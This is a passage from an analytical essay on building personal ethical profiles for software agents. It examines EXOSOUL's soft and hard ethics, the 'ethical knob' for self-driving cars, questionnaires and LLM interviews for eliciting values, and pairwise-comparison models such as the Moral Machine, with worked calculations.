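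Floridi also makes soft ethics conditional on the quality of the law. He limits it to what is feasible, legal and respectful of human rights. He thinks it would be a mistake to rely on soft ethics at all in a state that disregards human rights. Even in a state that respects them, hard ethics may be needed to change a particular law, and he cites the Irish abortion referendum of 2018 as an example.

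In their work on EXOSOUL, Donati and colleagues use both terms differently. Their soft ethics covers what is morally good or desirable, but also the freedom to choose and shape one's actions, practices and values according to one's own priorities, within the law. On Floridi's definition, a person can get soft ethics wrong. If travellers who can afford it ought to pay for their emissions, a rich man who refuses does wrong, even though he breaks no law. On the wider definition, his refusal is part of his soft ethics and has the same standing in his profile as Aurora's agreement has in hers.

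Alfieri and colleagues also change the meaning of hard ethics, though less noticeably. They describe it as compliance with laws, norms and accepted ways of behaving, whereas Floridi's hard ethics includes the grounds on which somebody might refuse to comply. In EXOSOUL's usage, neither hard nor soft ethics covers a person who breaks a law because she thinks it unjust.

The wider definition has an advantage for a profile, since the software need not decide who is right about carbon. But it also makes H depend heavily on where the owner is. Donati and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in which stricter laws, and the norms that come with them, leave less room for personal soft ethics. Aurora's scope could shrink when the train crosses a border, even if her profile stays the same.

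### Preferences at the edge

Suppose a landlord, Bruno, wants his software to reject applicants of foreign origin. Where the law forbids this, the choice is outside H and the software must not carry it out. This case is easy because legislators have already decided it.

Suppose Bruno is waiting at a public office. In the slot-swapping example of Donati and colleagues, the man in the wheelchair also has tattoos. Bruno's rule is to offer his earlier slot to people in wheelchairs unless they have tattoos. No law obliges him to give up his slot, so he presumably breaks none by choosing who gets it. The rule passes the legal half of H, and on the wide definition of soft ethics it belongs in his profile. Floridi's definition would at least allow us to say that Bruno ought not to treat people this way. Bruno makes only a few such choices a year by hand, and he may relent when he sees the man's face.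 His software would apply the rule every time, and the tattooed man would not know why nobody ever offers him a slot.

An unjust law raises the reverse problem, since the owner's preference is better than the rule that blocks it. If Rosa Parks had worn an exoskeleton whose software always put the law first, it would have given up her seat for her, overriding the conviction recorded in her profile. Findings on moral conviction suggest that this conflict will be common among the preferences people care about most, because authority influences those least.

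Designers have good reason not to build software that breaks laws whenever its owner disapproves of them. Bruno disapproves of anti-discrimination law, and a program can't reliably distinguish his case from Parks's. But software can refuse to break a law for its owner without obeying the law on her behalf. The formula for the scope suggests that if a choice falls outside H, the software has no authority to apply the profile, so it could hand the choice back to its owner. Parks would then have decided for herself whether to keep her seat. This wouldn't help Bruno much, since he would have to reject each applicant himself and answer for it.

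Some lawful and well-meant preferences are unfair because acting on them burdens other people. Suppose Aurora is third in a queue, a man in a wheelchair is tenth, and each person takes five minutes at the counter. If her software swaps their places, she waits 35 minutes longer and nobody else is delayed. If it lets him in ahead of her, she waits only five minutes longer, but so does each of the six people between them, who haven't agreed to it. Both acts express the same generous disposition, but only the swap is clearly hers to delegate to the software.

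### Who should choose the ethics of a car?

The sharpest dispute about harm to others concerns self-driving cars, where the harm may be death. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes a control that lets the passenger choose among three modes. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its passenger to save others, in egoistic mode it always protects the passenger, and in impartial mode it counts every life equally and minimises deaths.

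Contissa and colleagues' case for the knob is largely legal. If a human driver stays on course to save her own life and kills pedestrians, the law may excuse her on grounds of necessity. They doubt that this defence would cover a programmer who decides the same thing in advance, because he is in no danger himself. They argue that no jurisdiction would let him program a car to kill several people to save one. A passenger who sets the knob does have her life at stake, so the defence could excuse her from criminal liability, though she might still owe compensation. They also cite the philosopher Jason Millar, who argues that owners, rather than designers, should keep responsibility for moral choices that technology carries out for them.

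The ethical knob lets the passenger decide how much risk to bear for others, but not which strangers should die. If the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, and the passenger is in no danger, Contissa and colleagues hold that the setting should make no difference and the car should minimise deaths.

They also describe a knob that turns continuously, because real accidents involve risks more often than certainties. The passenger's life gets a weight x between 0 and 1, and the pedestrian's life gets 1 − x. Let p be the chance that swerving kills the passenger and q the chance that going straight kills the pedestrian. Swerving scores x·p, going straight scores (1 − x)·q, and the car takes the option with the lower score. With x = 0.6, p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, swerving scores 0.30 and going straight 0.36, so the car swerves. If q were 0.7, going straight would score 0.28 and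 the car would hit the pedestrian, although an impartial car (x = 0.5) would still swerve.

At extreme settings, the car will kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a small risk. Suppose that going straight is certain to kill the pedestrian, so q = 1. The car then goes straight whenever p, the risk to the passenger, is greater than (1 − x)/x. That threshold is about 67% at x = 0.6, just over 5% at x = 0.95, and about 1% at x = 0.99. Contissa and colleagues doubt that such extreme settings would be lawful. They want legislators or courts to fix the maximum setting and hold manufacturers liable for knobs that allow illegal choices, and they expect insurers to charge selfish passengers more.

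Gogoll and Müller took the opposing view in 2016, as Contissa and colleagues recount, and argued against letting people choose their own settings. They said that personal settings would lead to outcomes society doesn't want, and that a mandatory setting that minimises harm is in everyone's considered interest, even though it may sometimes sacrifice the person in the car. In their argument, owners face a prisoner's dilemma, much like the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues described, because each owner does better by choosing selfishly whatever the others do.

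Suppose two owners each choose between a car that minimises deaths and one that protects its passenger. If both choose to minimise deaths, each runs a risk of 2, in arbitrary units. If both choose protection, each runs a risk of 3, because the cars will kill several people to spare one. If only one chooses protection, her risk is 1 and the other owner's is 4. Protection lowers an owner's risk by 1 whatever the other owner does, so both choose it and each runs a risk of 3. A rule requiring both cars to minimise deaths would lower each owner's risk to 2.

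One reply is that a mandatory setting may keep people out of self-driving cars, as the purchase ratings collected by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest. If those cars are much safer than human drivers, the lost safety could outweigh the gain. The payoffs may also be wrong, because they leave out any concern owners have for other people's risk. In a representative German survey, Krügel showed people interactive pictures of ordinary traffic situations, and participants were willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users. This suggests that the dilemma may be milder for choices such as how much room to leave a cyclist. However, it is easy to be generous in a hypothetical choice, and a survey can't show how the same people would set a real car. Finally, insurance can change the incentives. In the example, each owner would do better with the car that minimises deaths if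 choosing the other car raised her premium by more than avoiding one unit of risk is worth to her.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* compares personal ethics settings, mandatory ones and none, and argues on both deontological and utilitarian grounds that cars should have none. Nobody would then choose a setting, but cars would still distribute risk, which Krügel thinks they do in regular traffic whether or not anyone explicitly programs them to.

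For deadly risks, Gogoll and Müller seem to have the stronger case, and the knob's defenders concede much of it. Once the law limits how selfish a setting can be, insurers charge for the selfishness still allowed, and the knob doesn't apply to choices between strangers, the passenger controls little beyond her own willingness to be altruistic, and there seems little reason to forbid that. An inferred profile would also lose the knob's legal advantage, which depends on the passenger having chosen the setting herself.

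Excluding every choice with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma would exclude too much. Carbon contributions have that structure, because each traveller saves 5 euros by leaving the box empty, but all of them may be worse off if everybody does. Perhaps legislators should make the contribution compulsory, which would remove it from H. Until they do, Aurora's choice does a tiny, diffuse harm that the law permits, whereas an egoistic car may kill a particular person who never agreed to the risk. The scope must therefore also depend on the size of the harm and whether it falls on somebody who had no say.

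### Recording a preference without endorsing it

If any preference is allowed, a questionnaire will turn up some bad ones. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the EXOSOUL model, which includes a scenario where ripe fruit hangs in a private park with an open gate and nobody around. If a respondent says he would steal some, and gives respect for the law little weight in explaining why, the model records a disposition to be "law defying", even though it is meant to capture ethics within the law. The 2026 version changes "steal some" to "grab one", on the grounds that taking fruit does no harm to society and many communities accept it. The change is probably fair, but it also shows that law and accepted custom, which the model groups together as hard ethics, can disagree.

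In the 2026 paper, Donati and colleagues argue that eliciting morally dubious preferences "is not the same as endorsing them, let alone implementing them". They expect systems to have built-in, non-negotiable constraints against acting on unlawful preferences. They would still have the systems record these preferences, because including morally dubious ones makes a profile more realistic and can prompt critical reflection. They accept that a tool that empowers people will empower some whose values are opposed to others', and compare it to a free press, which we value regardless of what it might publish.

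This is a good answer for Bruno the landlord. His software can record what he wants without carrying it out, and he might learn something from seeing the rule written down. But a stored label like "law defying" could hurt its owner if an employer or the police got hold of it, and the fruit-picker gains little from having it on file. For the lawful cases, the answer doesn't go far enough. When Bruno's software passes over the tattooed man, it has gone from eliciting a preference to implementing it, and no built-in constraint prevents that. The comparison with the press is also less helpful here, because a free press lets people publish opinions, whereas this software acts on them towards a particular person. A designer who doesn't want to help could decline to automate the rule without taking away Bruno's freedom. Bruno would then have to look at the man and decide for himself whether to offer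 him the slot.

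## Can a questionnaire produce a usable ethical profile?

The easiest way to fill Aurora's profile is to have her answer some questions when she installs the software. The software could then use her answers at the first carbon box, before it had recorded any of her choices. But her answers help only if they predict choices that the questions didn't cover, and predict them better than a guess made without any information about her. The EXOSOUL researchers have tried two questionnaires on real respondents. The first predicted little, and the results published with the second don't include a test of whether it meets this standard.

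### Sorting people by character

In *Exosoul*, Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues (2022) looked for a small number of default profiles. In their plan, a questionnaire assigns each new user a default, and the software then adjusts it to her choices, which she confirms each time. To find the defaults, they surveyed 330 people at the University of L'Aquila (average age 20.5).

Respondents rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I tend to manipulate others to get my way". The statements came mostly from established psychological scales and measured seven things:

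- idealism (roughly, the belief that one should never harm others)
- relativism (the belief that right and wrong depend on the situation)
- honesty and humility
- conscientiousness
- Machiavellianism
- narcissism
- normativism (the view that external norms and ideals determine what has value)

The researchers removed 13 people with extreme scores and ran a cluster analysis, which groups people whose scores are similar. They settled on two clusters and named them "virtuous" (210 people) and "opportunist" (107). The virtuous cluster scored higher on idealism, honesty and conscientiousness, and lower on relativism, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The clusters didn't differ on normativism.

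The same people also reported how often they did certain things online, such as using a friend's photo without permission, running unlicensed software, or reading a site's privacy policy before registering. The opportunists reported more privacy violations (F = 26.09), more copyright infringement (F = 29.89) and less caution (F = 6.37). F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. With two clusters and 317 people, the share of the variance that the clusters explain is

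F / (F + 315)

The researchers also tried four clusters, to match a theory that sorts people into four moral types by their idealism and relativism. With four clusters, the formula becomes 3F / (3F + 313).

| Self-reported behaviour | Variance explained by two clusters | Variance explained by four clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy violations | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| Copyright infringement | 8.7% | 8.3% |
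| Caution | 2.0% | 3.5% |

More than 90% of the variation in each behaviour lies within the clusters, and doubling the number of clusters hardly helps. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen opportunist will have reported more privacy violations than a randomly chosen virtuous person about two times in three. The groups do differ, but acting in one person's name on the strength of that difference would be reckless.

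The paper also reports a discriminant analysis, which predicts what group a person belongs to. It assigned 98.7% of respondents to the correct cluster, and 98.1% in a cross-validated check. Both the clusters and the predictions were based on the same seven scores, with no data on online behaviour, so the accuracy would probably be high even if the respondents formed no natural groups. The clustering method splits people along a straight boundary, and the discriminant analysis then finds that boundary again.

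Even the 8% or so for privacy violations may be an overestimate, because the traits and the behaviour both come from self-reports in one 15-minute sitting. A respondent who wants to look good will deny both manipulating people and pirating software. Removing the 13 extreme respondents is normal statistical practice, but people like them might also want an exoskeleton, and a default profile would serve them badly.

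In their 2023 paper, Alfieri and colleagues abandoned this method because of its "poor predictive powers". They concluded that a label such as "Machiavellian" was neither necessary nor sufficient to determine how a person would act in specific circumstances. They also disliked the judgement in such labels, understandably, since Aurora would not want her own software to classify her as an "opportunist".

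Questionnaires about values may not be a better starting point. The best known is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, later refined to 19, which includes benevolence, conformity, self-direction and hedonism. Donati and colleagues object that these terms aren't purely descriptive. People tend to assume that benevolence is good, so their ratings may reflect what they think they ought to value. Like other general declarations, these ratings are also hard to translate into particular choices. If Aurora gives benevolence a top rating, we still don't know whether she thinks giving a railway 5 euros is benevolent.

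The questionnaire based on moral foundations theory comes a little closer. Respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong and how much they agree with moral statements, but they still don't say what they would do.

### Thirteen small dilemmas

The thirteen scenarios in the 2023 questionnaire ask about actions, and each ends in a yes-or-no question. In one, the respondent finds a wallet with 1,000 euros and no ID in it, and is asked whether he would take it to the police. In another, Wikipedia, which he reads every day, requests a small donation, and he is asked whether he would give. He then rates from 1 to 5 how much each of four reasons influenced his choice: the consequences for others, the consequences for himself, his personal experiences, and respect for the law. The four reasons come from combining two distinctions, between oneself and others and between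 consequences and rules.

This is a clear improvement. The Wikipedia request is nearly the same choice as the carbon box, and the ratings offer some hope of telling apart people who act alike for different reasons. In the first trial, 122 people took part and 88 finished, in an average of 26 minutes. Alfieri and colleagues give the average ratings for these two answers, among others:

| Reason | Wouldn't tell an acquaintance about a lie that harms her good name (14 people) | Wouldn't steal ripe fruit from a private park with an open gate (76 people) |
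|---|---|---|
| Consequences for others | 3.86 | 3.42 |
| Consequences for me | 4.36 | 3.76 |
| Personal experiences | 4.43 | 4.01 |
| Respect for the law | 1.71 | 4.04 |

The ratings for the law make sense, since no law obliges anyone to pass on gossip, while taking the fruit is theft. The ratings for personal experience are more of a problem. The researchers interpret the answers about the lie as driven mainly by consequences for oneself, but personal experience scored slightly higher than those consequences. In the fruit scenario, it almost tied with the law, the reason this scenario was meant to bring out. Personal experience averaged above 4 in every result they report, reaching 4.70 among the ten people who would donate to Wikipedia.

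A reason that nearly everybody rates highly doesn't help distinguish one person from another. It is also vague, since one respondent may leave the fruit because a farmer once shouted at him, and another because her grandparents kept an orchard. The researchers acknowledged that this rating is "not very informative" and planned to replace it with two ratings, one for the gratification people get from a choice and one for the image of themselves it presents to others.

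The paper doesn't discuss a further difficulty with the yes-or-no answers, which is that most people gave the same answer in each of the five scenarios with published results. Of the 88 respondents, 83 wouldn't secretly raise their own exam grades, 78 wouldn't donate to Wikipedia, 76 wouldn't steal the fruit, 74 would report the lie, and 70 would urge a roommate to shower less during water rationing. A program that gave everyone the majority answer, without using a profile, would be right in 381 of 440 cases, or 87%.

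So even a profile that was right nine times in ten would be only slightly better than having no profile on questions like these. An owner needs her profile to predict where she departs from the majority. For the Wikipedia request, it would have to identify the ten donors, and it is not yet known whether their answers to the other twelve scenarios would have made that possible.

### From an answer to a stored disposition

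To build a profile from the thirteen answers, the software has to turn each one into a rule that it can use elsewhere, and it would help to screen out careless answers first. In 2024, Donati and colleagues proposed doing this screening with a "moral oracle", a component that checks whether a respondent's reasons fit the action. In one example, a post office's queueing machine has broken down and a clerk is writing out numbers by hand. The oracle accepts an answer if the respondent chooses to help and rates the consequences for others at 4, but rejects it if she gives the same rating and doesn't help. Yet she may have thought that a second person handing out numbers would add to the confusion. The paper left open how the oracle would work.

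The 2026 model replaces it with arithmetic. The steps are as follows.

1. The designer of a scenario describes its setting with true-or-false variables, such as "presence of desirable object" for the fruit.
2. The designer describes each available action with four numbers from 1 to 5, one for each of the four reasons.
3. The respondent, who sees only the scenario in plain language, chooses an action and rates the same four reasons.
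4. The software measures how similar her ratings are to the designer's description of the action she chose.
5. If they are similar enough, it stores a disposition. In this setting, with these actions available, she tends to choose an action with this description.

For the fourth step, Donati and colleagues suggest the Ruzicka index. The software identifies the smaller and larger of the two numbers for each reason, then divides the sum of the smaller numbers by the sum of the larger ones. Identical ratings score 1. In their example, an answer has to score more than 0.7.

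The table shows the fruit example, with an invented second respondent who takes some fruit because it would otherwise rot.

| Reason | Designer: taking fruit | Designer: leaving it | Respondent in the example, who takes fruit | Respondent who takes fruit to prevent waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences for others | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Consequences for me | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Social norms | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
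| Personal experience | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

For the respondent in the example, the calculation is

(1 + 4 + 1 + 3) / (1 + 5 + 1 + 5) = 9/12 = 0.75

This is above 0.7, so the software stores the disposition. For the respondent who wants to prevent waste, it is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 2) / (5 + 4 + 3 + 3) = 5/15 ≈ 0.33

The software discards her answer, and her profile contains nothing about the fruit. Although she took the fruit, her ratings are much closer to the designer's description of leaving it (11/16 ≈ 0.69).

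Many other sets of ratings also fail. Anyone who takes the fruit and rates the consequences for others at 5 fails the test, even if the other three ratings match the designer's exactly, because the score is then 9/13, or about 0.69. Only 51 of the 625 possible sets of ratings pass for taking the fruit. The people who pass are the fruit-takers the designer had in mind, who act for themselves and don't worry about norms. The test excludes people with unusual reasons, who most need a personal profile.

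Answers that pass also lose information. The respondent's own ratings, (1, 5, 1, 5), only determine whether his answer is accepted. The stored disposition contains the designer's description of the action, (1, 4, 1, 3), so two people who take the fruit for somewhat different reasons get identical records if both pass.

Donati and colleagues recognise that waste could matter. They describe a variant in which fruit also lies on the ground, which may suggest that nobody is harvesting it and lead some people to change their answer from no to yes. They also allow designers to use individual descriptions of actions in place of a single objective one. But if the description came from the respondent's own ratings, every answer would pass and the test would be pointless. A low score means the respondent has surprised the designer, so it would be better to keep the test and have the software ask the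 respondent why. If she had ticked the wrong box, she could correct it, and if she wanted to save the fruit, the designer would learn that the description was too narrow.

The 2023 answers provide a rough check on the designer's numbers. In the model's example, leaving the fruit scores 2 for consequences for oneself, but the 76 people who said they would leave it rated that reason 3.76 on average. Although the example's numbers are only illustrative, a real designer would also be guessing unless she surveyed people first.

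Anyone loading the 2023 answers into the 2026 model also has to reorder the reasons. In 2023, personal experience was third and respect for the law fourth, while in 2026 social norms are third and personal experience is fourth. Suppose somebody leaves the fruit and rates the 2023 reasons (4, 2, 1, 5), meaning that the law mattered a great deal to him and experience hardly at all. In the new order, his ratings become (4, 2, 5, 1) and score 12/16 = 0.75, so the software accepts his answer. If an engineer forgets to reorder them, the ratings score 11/17, or about 0.65, and the software rejects it. Even after reordering, the reasons don't quite match, because the law and social norms can conflict.

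All of this comes from working through the formulas. Until somebody runs the model on data, nobody will know how many real answers the test would reject or whether the dispositions it stores would predict anything.

### Asking for a moral theory

Another approach is to find out which moral theory a person holds and let the software reason from that. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) proposes machines that can follow different theories, and its model, Genet, lets the user choose one. But most users don't know the names of the theories, so *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents* (Seakgwa, 2024) presents three tools that work out which one they hold. Each sorts users into utilitarians (who want the best overall consequences), deontologists (who put moral duties first), egoists (who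 put their own interests first) and believers in divine command theory (who think right and wrong depend on God's commands).

One tool used 34 statements from published psychological scales. Another used 31 short scenarios about values such as care, loyalty and sanctity. The third used thought experiments in which users picked the principle they would apply. Of the 40 people who tried a tool, 20 completed the study, and 17 of them were computer science students. The tools classed 12 as utilitarians, 6 as deontologists and 2 as egoists. Users found all three tools acceptably easy to use.

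To check the results, Seakgwa compared people's scores for each theory with their judgements about new dilemmas and with how much they agreed with a plain statement of the theory. Only two of the 24 correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one at the usual threshold.

One of the two, a perfect correlation between belief in divine command theory and judgements in related dilemmas, is uninformative because it rests on three people, two of whom had identical scores on both measures. That leaves two distinct points, which a straight line always fits. The other, a correlation of 0.80 between the scenario tool's utilitarian score and agreement with utilitarianism, comes from nine people.

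Seakgwa acknowledges that with groups this small, only a correlation of about 0.9 would have shown up reliably, so the study can't show that the tools don't work. The individual answers are more informative. One person whom the first tool classed as a utilitarian rated the plain statement of utilitarianism 5 out of 5, but also rated both deontology and divine command theory 4, so any single label would misdescribe this person. Seakgwa notes that the developers of the utilitarianism scale, who had 960 participants, also argued that ordinary people don't judge by a single preferred theory.

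The tools did better with the two moral philosophers in the sample. They classified both as utilitarians, and both philosophers described their own views as at least partly utilitarian. Perhaps the tools can identify an ethical theory when a person already holds one.

Even a correct label might not determine what the software should do with Aurora's box. If she were a utilitarian, the software would still have to work out whether her 5 euros would do more good elsewhere, and if she were a deontologist, it would have to work out whether she thinks she has a duty to pay for her emissions. Seakgwa defends the project by arguing that people may hold rough "proto-theories" that influence their judgements to some degree, so a machine that follows the user's closest theory should match her better than one that applies the same theory to everybody. This is plausible, but Seakgwa adds that it still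 needs to be tested empirically.

### Interviews by language models

All these tools fix their questions in advance, so the woman who takes the fruit never gets a chance to mention that it was rotting. A language model could write a follow-up question that gives her that chance. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 write each question based on a topic and the conversation so far, a method they call generative active task elicitation. GPT-4 wrote cases for the user to judge in one version, yes-or-no questions in another, and open-ended questions in a third. Users could answer at any length in all three. GPT-4 then used the transcript to estimate the probability that the user would say yes to a new case.

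The researchers tested three topics, which were when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, which articles a person would like to read, and which email addresses a program should accept as valid. Participants spent five minutes with the interviewer and then judged cases that hadn't come up in the interview. The EXOSOUL questionnaire still needs this kind of test. GPT-4 predicted each judgment, and its score was the probability it had given to the participant's answer. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when the participant said no. The researchers also measured how quickly the score improved during the conversation. For comparison, other participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences or, for the articles, labelled examples.

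The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of topic and method. Li and colleagues found that the interviews were often more informative than the written paragraphs or labels. Participants said that the interviews took less effort and brought up considerations they hadn't thought of. This is the most encouraging result for any of these methods. Current language models are far more capable than the 2023 version of GPT-4, so repeating the study might well produce better results.

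These interviews are still some way from producing a profile that software could use to act for Aurora. The interviews about bread predicted judgements about bread, but an ethical profile has to cover many topics. Thirteen topics at five minutes each would take 65 minutes, two and a half times as long as the EXOSOUL questionnaire. Participants also judged when stealing was appropriate, not what they would do themselves or let software do for them.

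How long an interview is worth its owner's time depends on what the software will do with the answers. Li and colleagues express the trade-off as a quantity to minimise:

α × (the user's time and effort) + β × (disagreement between the software's predictions and the user's own choices)

The weights α and β set how much each of these matters. Mistakes are worse for Aurora when the software enforces than when it only recommends, so β should be higher for enforcement, which may justify a longer interview.

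Some of the new considerations may also be preferences that the questions created. For example, a participant may start to care whether the baker was poor only because a question from GPT-4 mentioned it. The prediction may then succeed only because the same consideration comes up again in the test.

An interviewer that adapts to earlier answers can also save time by choosing the question likely to reveal the most about the person's preferences. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) tested this strategy on simulated people. The strategy made elicitation more efficient when their answers contained small random errors, but less efficient when their preferences were very unstable. It also depended on the software having a suitable model of how people decide. It can work poorly if, for example, the software models Aurora as adding up weighted considerations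 when she actually follows a couple of simple rules, such as "never pay extra when someone else made me travel".

A transcript makes an awkward profile because its owner can't easily tell which of her remarks the software will use to decide the next case. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes moral graph elicitation, a method that produces a more readable result. A language model interviews people and writes "values cards" that describe what matters to them in a given context. The method also records which of two cards is wiser for that context, and these comparisons link the cards into a "moral graph". Participants overwhelmingly endorsed their cards and said the process gave them a better idea of what was important to them.

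The cards let owners see and approve what the software has recorded, which the disposition model doesn't require. But people can approve of a description without acting on it, especially if it is flattering. Almost anybody would be pleased with "You care about leaving the world in a good state for others", and it doesn't settle whether to tick the box. The graph is also meant for a different purpose, which is to combine many people's values to guide AI models that they share. If Aurora's assistant followed the links between cards, it might replace her view with one that other people consider wiser.

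For a personal profile, it would make more sense to keep the interview and end it with a few specific rules. Aurora's might include "pay up to 5 euros if the money really cuts emissions" and "don't pay if my employer booked the trip". She could correct these in a minute. Researchers could also test them in a way that none of these studies has, by giving a few hundred people some new optional boxes and counting how often rules like Aurora's predict a person's choice better than the majority answer does.

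## Can moral weights be learned from choices between two cases?

Software could show Aurora two options at a time, have her choose the better one, and infer from her choices how much each feature of the options matters to her. These choices, called pairwise comparisons, are quick to make and don't require her to put her ethics into words.

In the standard model, a list of numbers x describes each option's features, and a list of weights w describes the person. An option's score, w·x, is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The chance that she chooses option A over option B is

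P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(xA − xB)))

The chance that she chooses A is 50% if the scores are equal, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The software looks for the weights that make her answers most probable.

Suppose Aurora is choosing between two T-shirts that differ only in price and in whether an independent body certifies that the factory treats its workers fairly. Certification has a weight of 2, and each euro of price has a weight of −0.5. If the certified shirt costs p euros more, its score is higher by 2 − 0.5p.

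| Extra price of the certified shirt | Lead | Chance that she buys it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 euro | 1.5 | 82% |
| 2 euros | 1 | 73% |
| 3 euros | 0.5 | 62% |
| 4 euros | 0 | 50% |
| 10 euros | −3 | 5% |

The model scores the two options equally when the price difference is 4 euros, so these weights imply that certification is worth 4 euros to Aurora. That may well describe her fairly, since she cares about factory workers and also has rent to pay.

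Her friend Marta never buys uncertified clothes. Suppose the software asks Marta about premiums of 1, 2 and 3 euros, and she picks the certified shirt each time. Weights of 20 and −5 give those three answers a combined probability of about 99%, but they still put the switching point at 4 euros. At a premium of 10 euros, the software would predict with near certainty that Marta buys the uncertified shirt. Weights of 20 and −0.5 fit her answers just as well and put the switching point at 40 euros. Her answers don't show which weights are right, so the prediction at 10 euros depends on whatever assumption the programmer used to choose between them.

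Asking Marta about larger premiums would solve most of the problem, but no weights describe her exactly. If price has any negative weight, a large enough premium outweighs certification. If price has no weight, the model scores a certified shirt the same at 20 euros as at 200, but Marta prefers the cheaper one. In practice, a designer can get close. If premiums never exceed 100 euros, a model with a certification weight of 55 and a price weight of −0.5 per euro predicts that she will choose the certified shirt at least 99% of the time.

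### Values that resist a price

Marta's refusal reflects a protected value, which Baron and Spranca (1997) described in *Protected Values* as one that resists trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones. They proposed that such values come from rules about actions. Marta is concerned about taking part in the sale, not only about its effect on the workers. Lim and Baron give the example of someone who, when asked how many species should be allowed to die out each year, says none, under any circumstances.

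The theory in *Protected Values* also has other consequences that a weighted sum handles badly. One is insensitivity to quantity. If Marta thinks buying one sweatshop shirt breaks her rule, buying ten may seem hardly worse to her, but a weight on the number of shirts makes ten of them ten times as bad. Another is agent relativity, meaning that her rule is about what she does herself. She might refuse to buy one shirt even if her purchase somehow stopped two other people from buying theirs.

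Economists face the same difficulty when they try to price public goods. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* points out that the rate at which another good can replace a protected good is infinite. One person with such a value makes a population's average willingness to pay meaningless.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls exchanges that put a price on something people hold sacred "taboo trade-offs", and people tend to refuse them on moral grounds. An assistant that asks Marta how many euros would get her to buy a shirt made with forced labour may offend her. However, people's protected values seem less absolute than they claim. In later experiments, people who said that quantity made no difference still expressed fewer protected values when the violation was small or unlikely. Marta may forget her rule when a hotel gives her free slippers.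 A sensible design would store "never" as a rule that the software checks before it adds up any weights, and would test the rule on a few mild cases before relying on it.

When a protected value is at stake, doing nothing is not necessarily the safest choice for software. Baron's *Protected values and omission bias* reports three experiments in which protected values went with a stronger bias against harmful acts than against harmful omissions. But *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* describes a study of environmental scenarios in which protected values were more often tied to a duty to act. If Aurora's view of carbon is of that sort, leaving the box empty would violate it. In the same study, people with strong protected values answered alike whether the question described the outcomes as gains or as losses, while people with few such values did not. Rewording a question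 might therefore be an easy way to find out whether a refusal is firm.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of moral pairwise comparisons comes from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups the car should spare. The groups were made up from twenty kinds of character, including doctors, athletes, pregnant women and dogs. Each session had 13 dilemmas. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) reports a total of roughly forty million decisions from more than two hundred countries.

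According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Edmond Awad, one of the researchers behind the site, said its purpose was to describe people's preferences. He was also among the researchers who proposed using the data to automate decisions. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people as follows.

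1. They described each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of each kind of character and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.
2. They estimated a set of weights for each voter, using a formula very close to the one above.
3. They averaged the weights of all 1.3 million voters.
4. For a new dilemma, the system chose the outcome with the highest score under the average weights.

When choosing between two outcomes, the system matched the result of a simulated vote 98.2% of the time. The votes came from estimated models of the voters, because nobody knew how 1.3 million real people would vote on a new dilemma. The figure shows that averaging these models lost little compared with holding the simulated vote. It doesn't show how well the system predicted any one voter.

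The model could hardly have predicted each voter's choices well, because it had 23 weights to set and each voter had answered only about 14 questions. With fewer answers than weights, some set of weights will perfectly reproduce almost any pattern of answers, even random ones. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged that 14 comparisons might be too few. They pointed to a project with a food charity in Pittsburgh, where many participants answered as many as 100 comparisons about who should receive donations, and the model fitted to each person predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. So the method can work for one person, given enough answers about one narrow kind of choice.

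Even perfectly estimated averages would make a poor profile of a person. Suppose six of ten shoppers give certification a weight of 0, the other four give it a weight of 10, and all ten give each euro a weight of −0.5. The average weight for certification is 4. At a premium of 6 euros, a shopper with that weight would buy the certified shirt with a probability of 73%. Each of the six has a 5% chance of buying it, and each of the four has a 99.9% chance. The average matches none of the ten shoppers, and relying on it would favour a purchase that most of them would reject.

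Noothigattu and colleagues quote an argument that aggregating many people's views is useful because it cancels out each person's idiosyncratic moral mistakes. That could be an advantage for a rule everybody has to live under, but it is a drawback for Aurora's assistant because aggregation also cancels out her considered differences from other people.

### Borrowing from other people

A compromise is to use a person's own answers and fill the gaps with what is known about other people. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, did this with a hierarchical model. It uses the standard formula for each person's choices and assumes that people's weights follow a bell curve around a group average. The software estimates the individual weights, the average and the spread at the same time. It also estimates which weights tend to go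 together. If people who care a lot about infants usually care about pregnant women too, the software can use an answer about infants to estimate both weights.

Kim and colleagues tested the model on answers from ten thousand visitors to the Moral Machine. They used each person's first eight answers to predict the remaining five, and varied the group size from 4 to 128 people. Predictions improved as the group grew. A model that treated each person separately didn't improve, because it didn't use other people's answers.

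For a single weight, pooling works roughly like this. Let m be the group's average weight, s the spread of weights between people, e the estimate from Aurora's own answers, and r the uncertainty of that estimate. Then

pooled weight = (m/s² + e/r²) / (1/s² + 1/r²)

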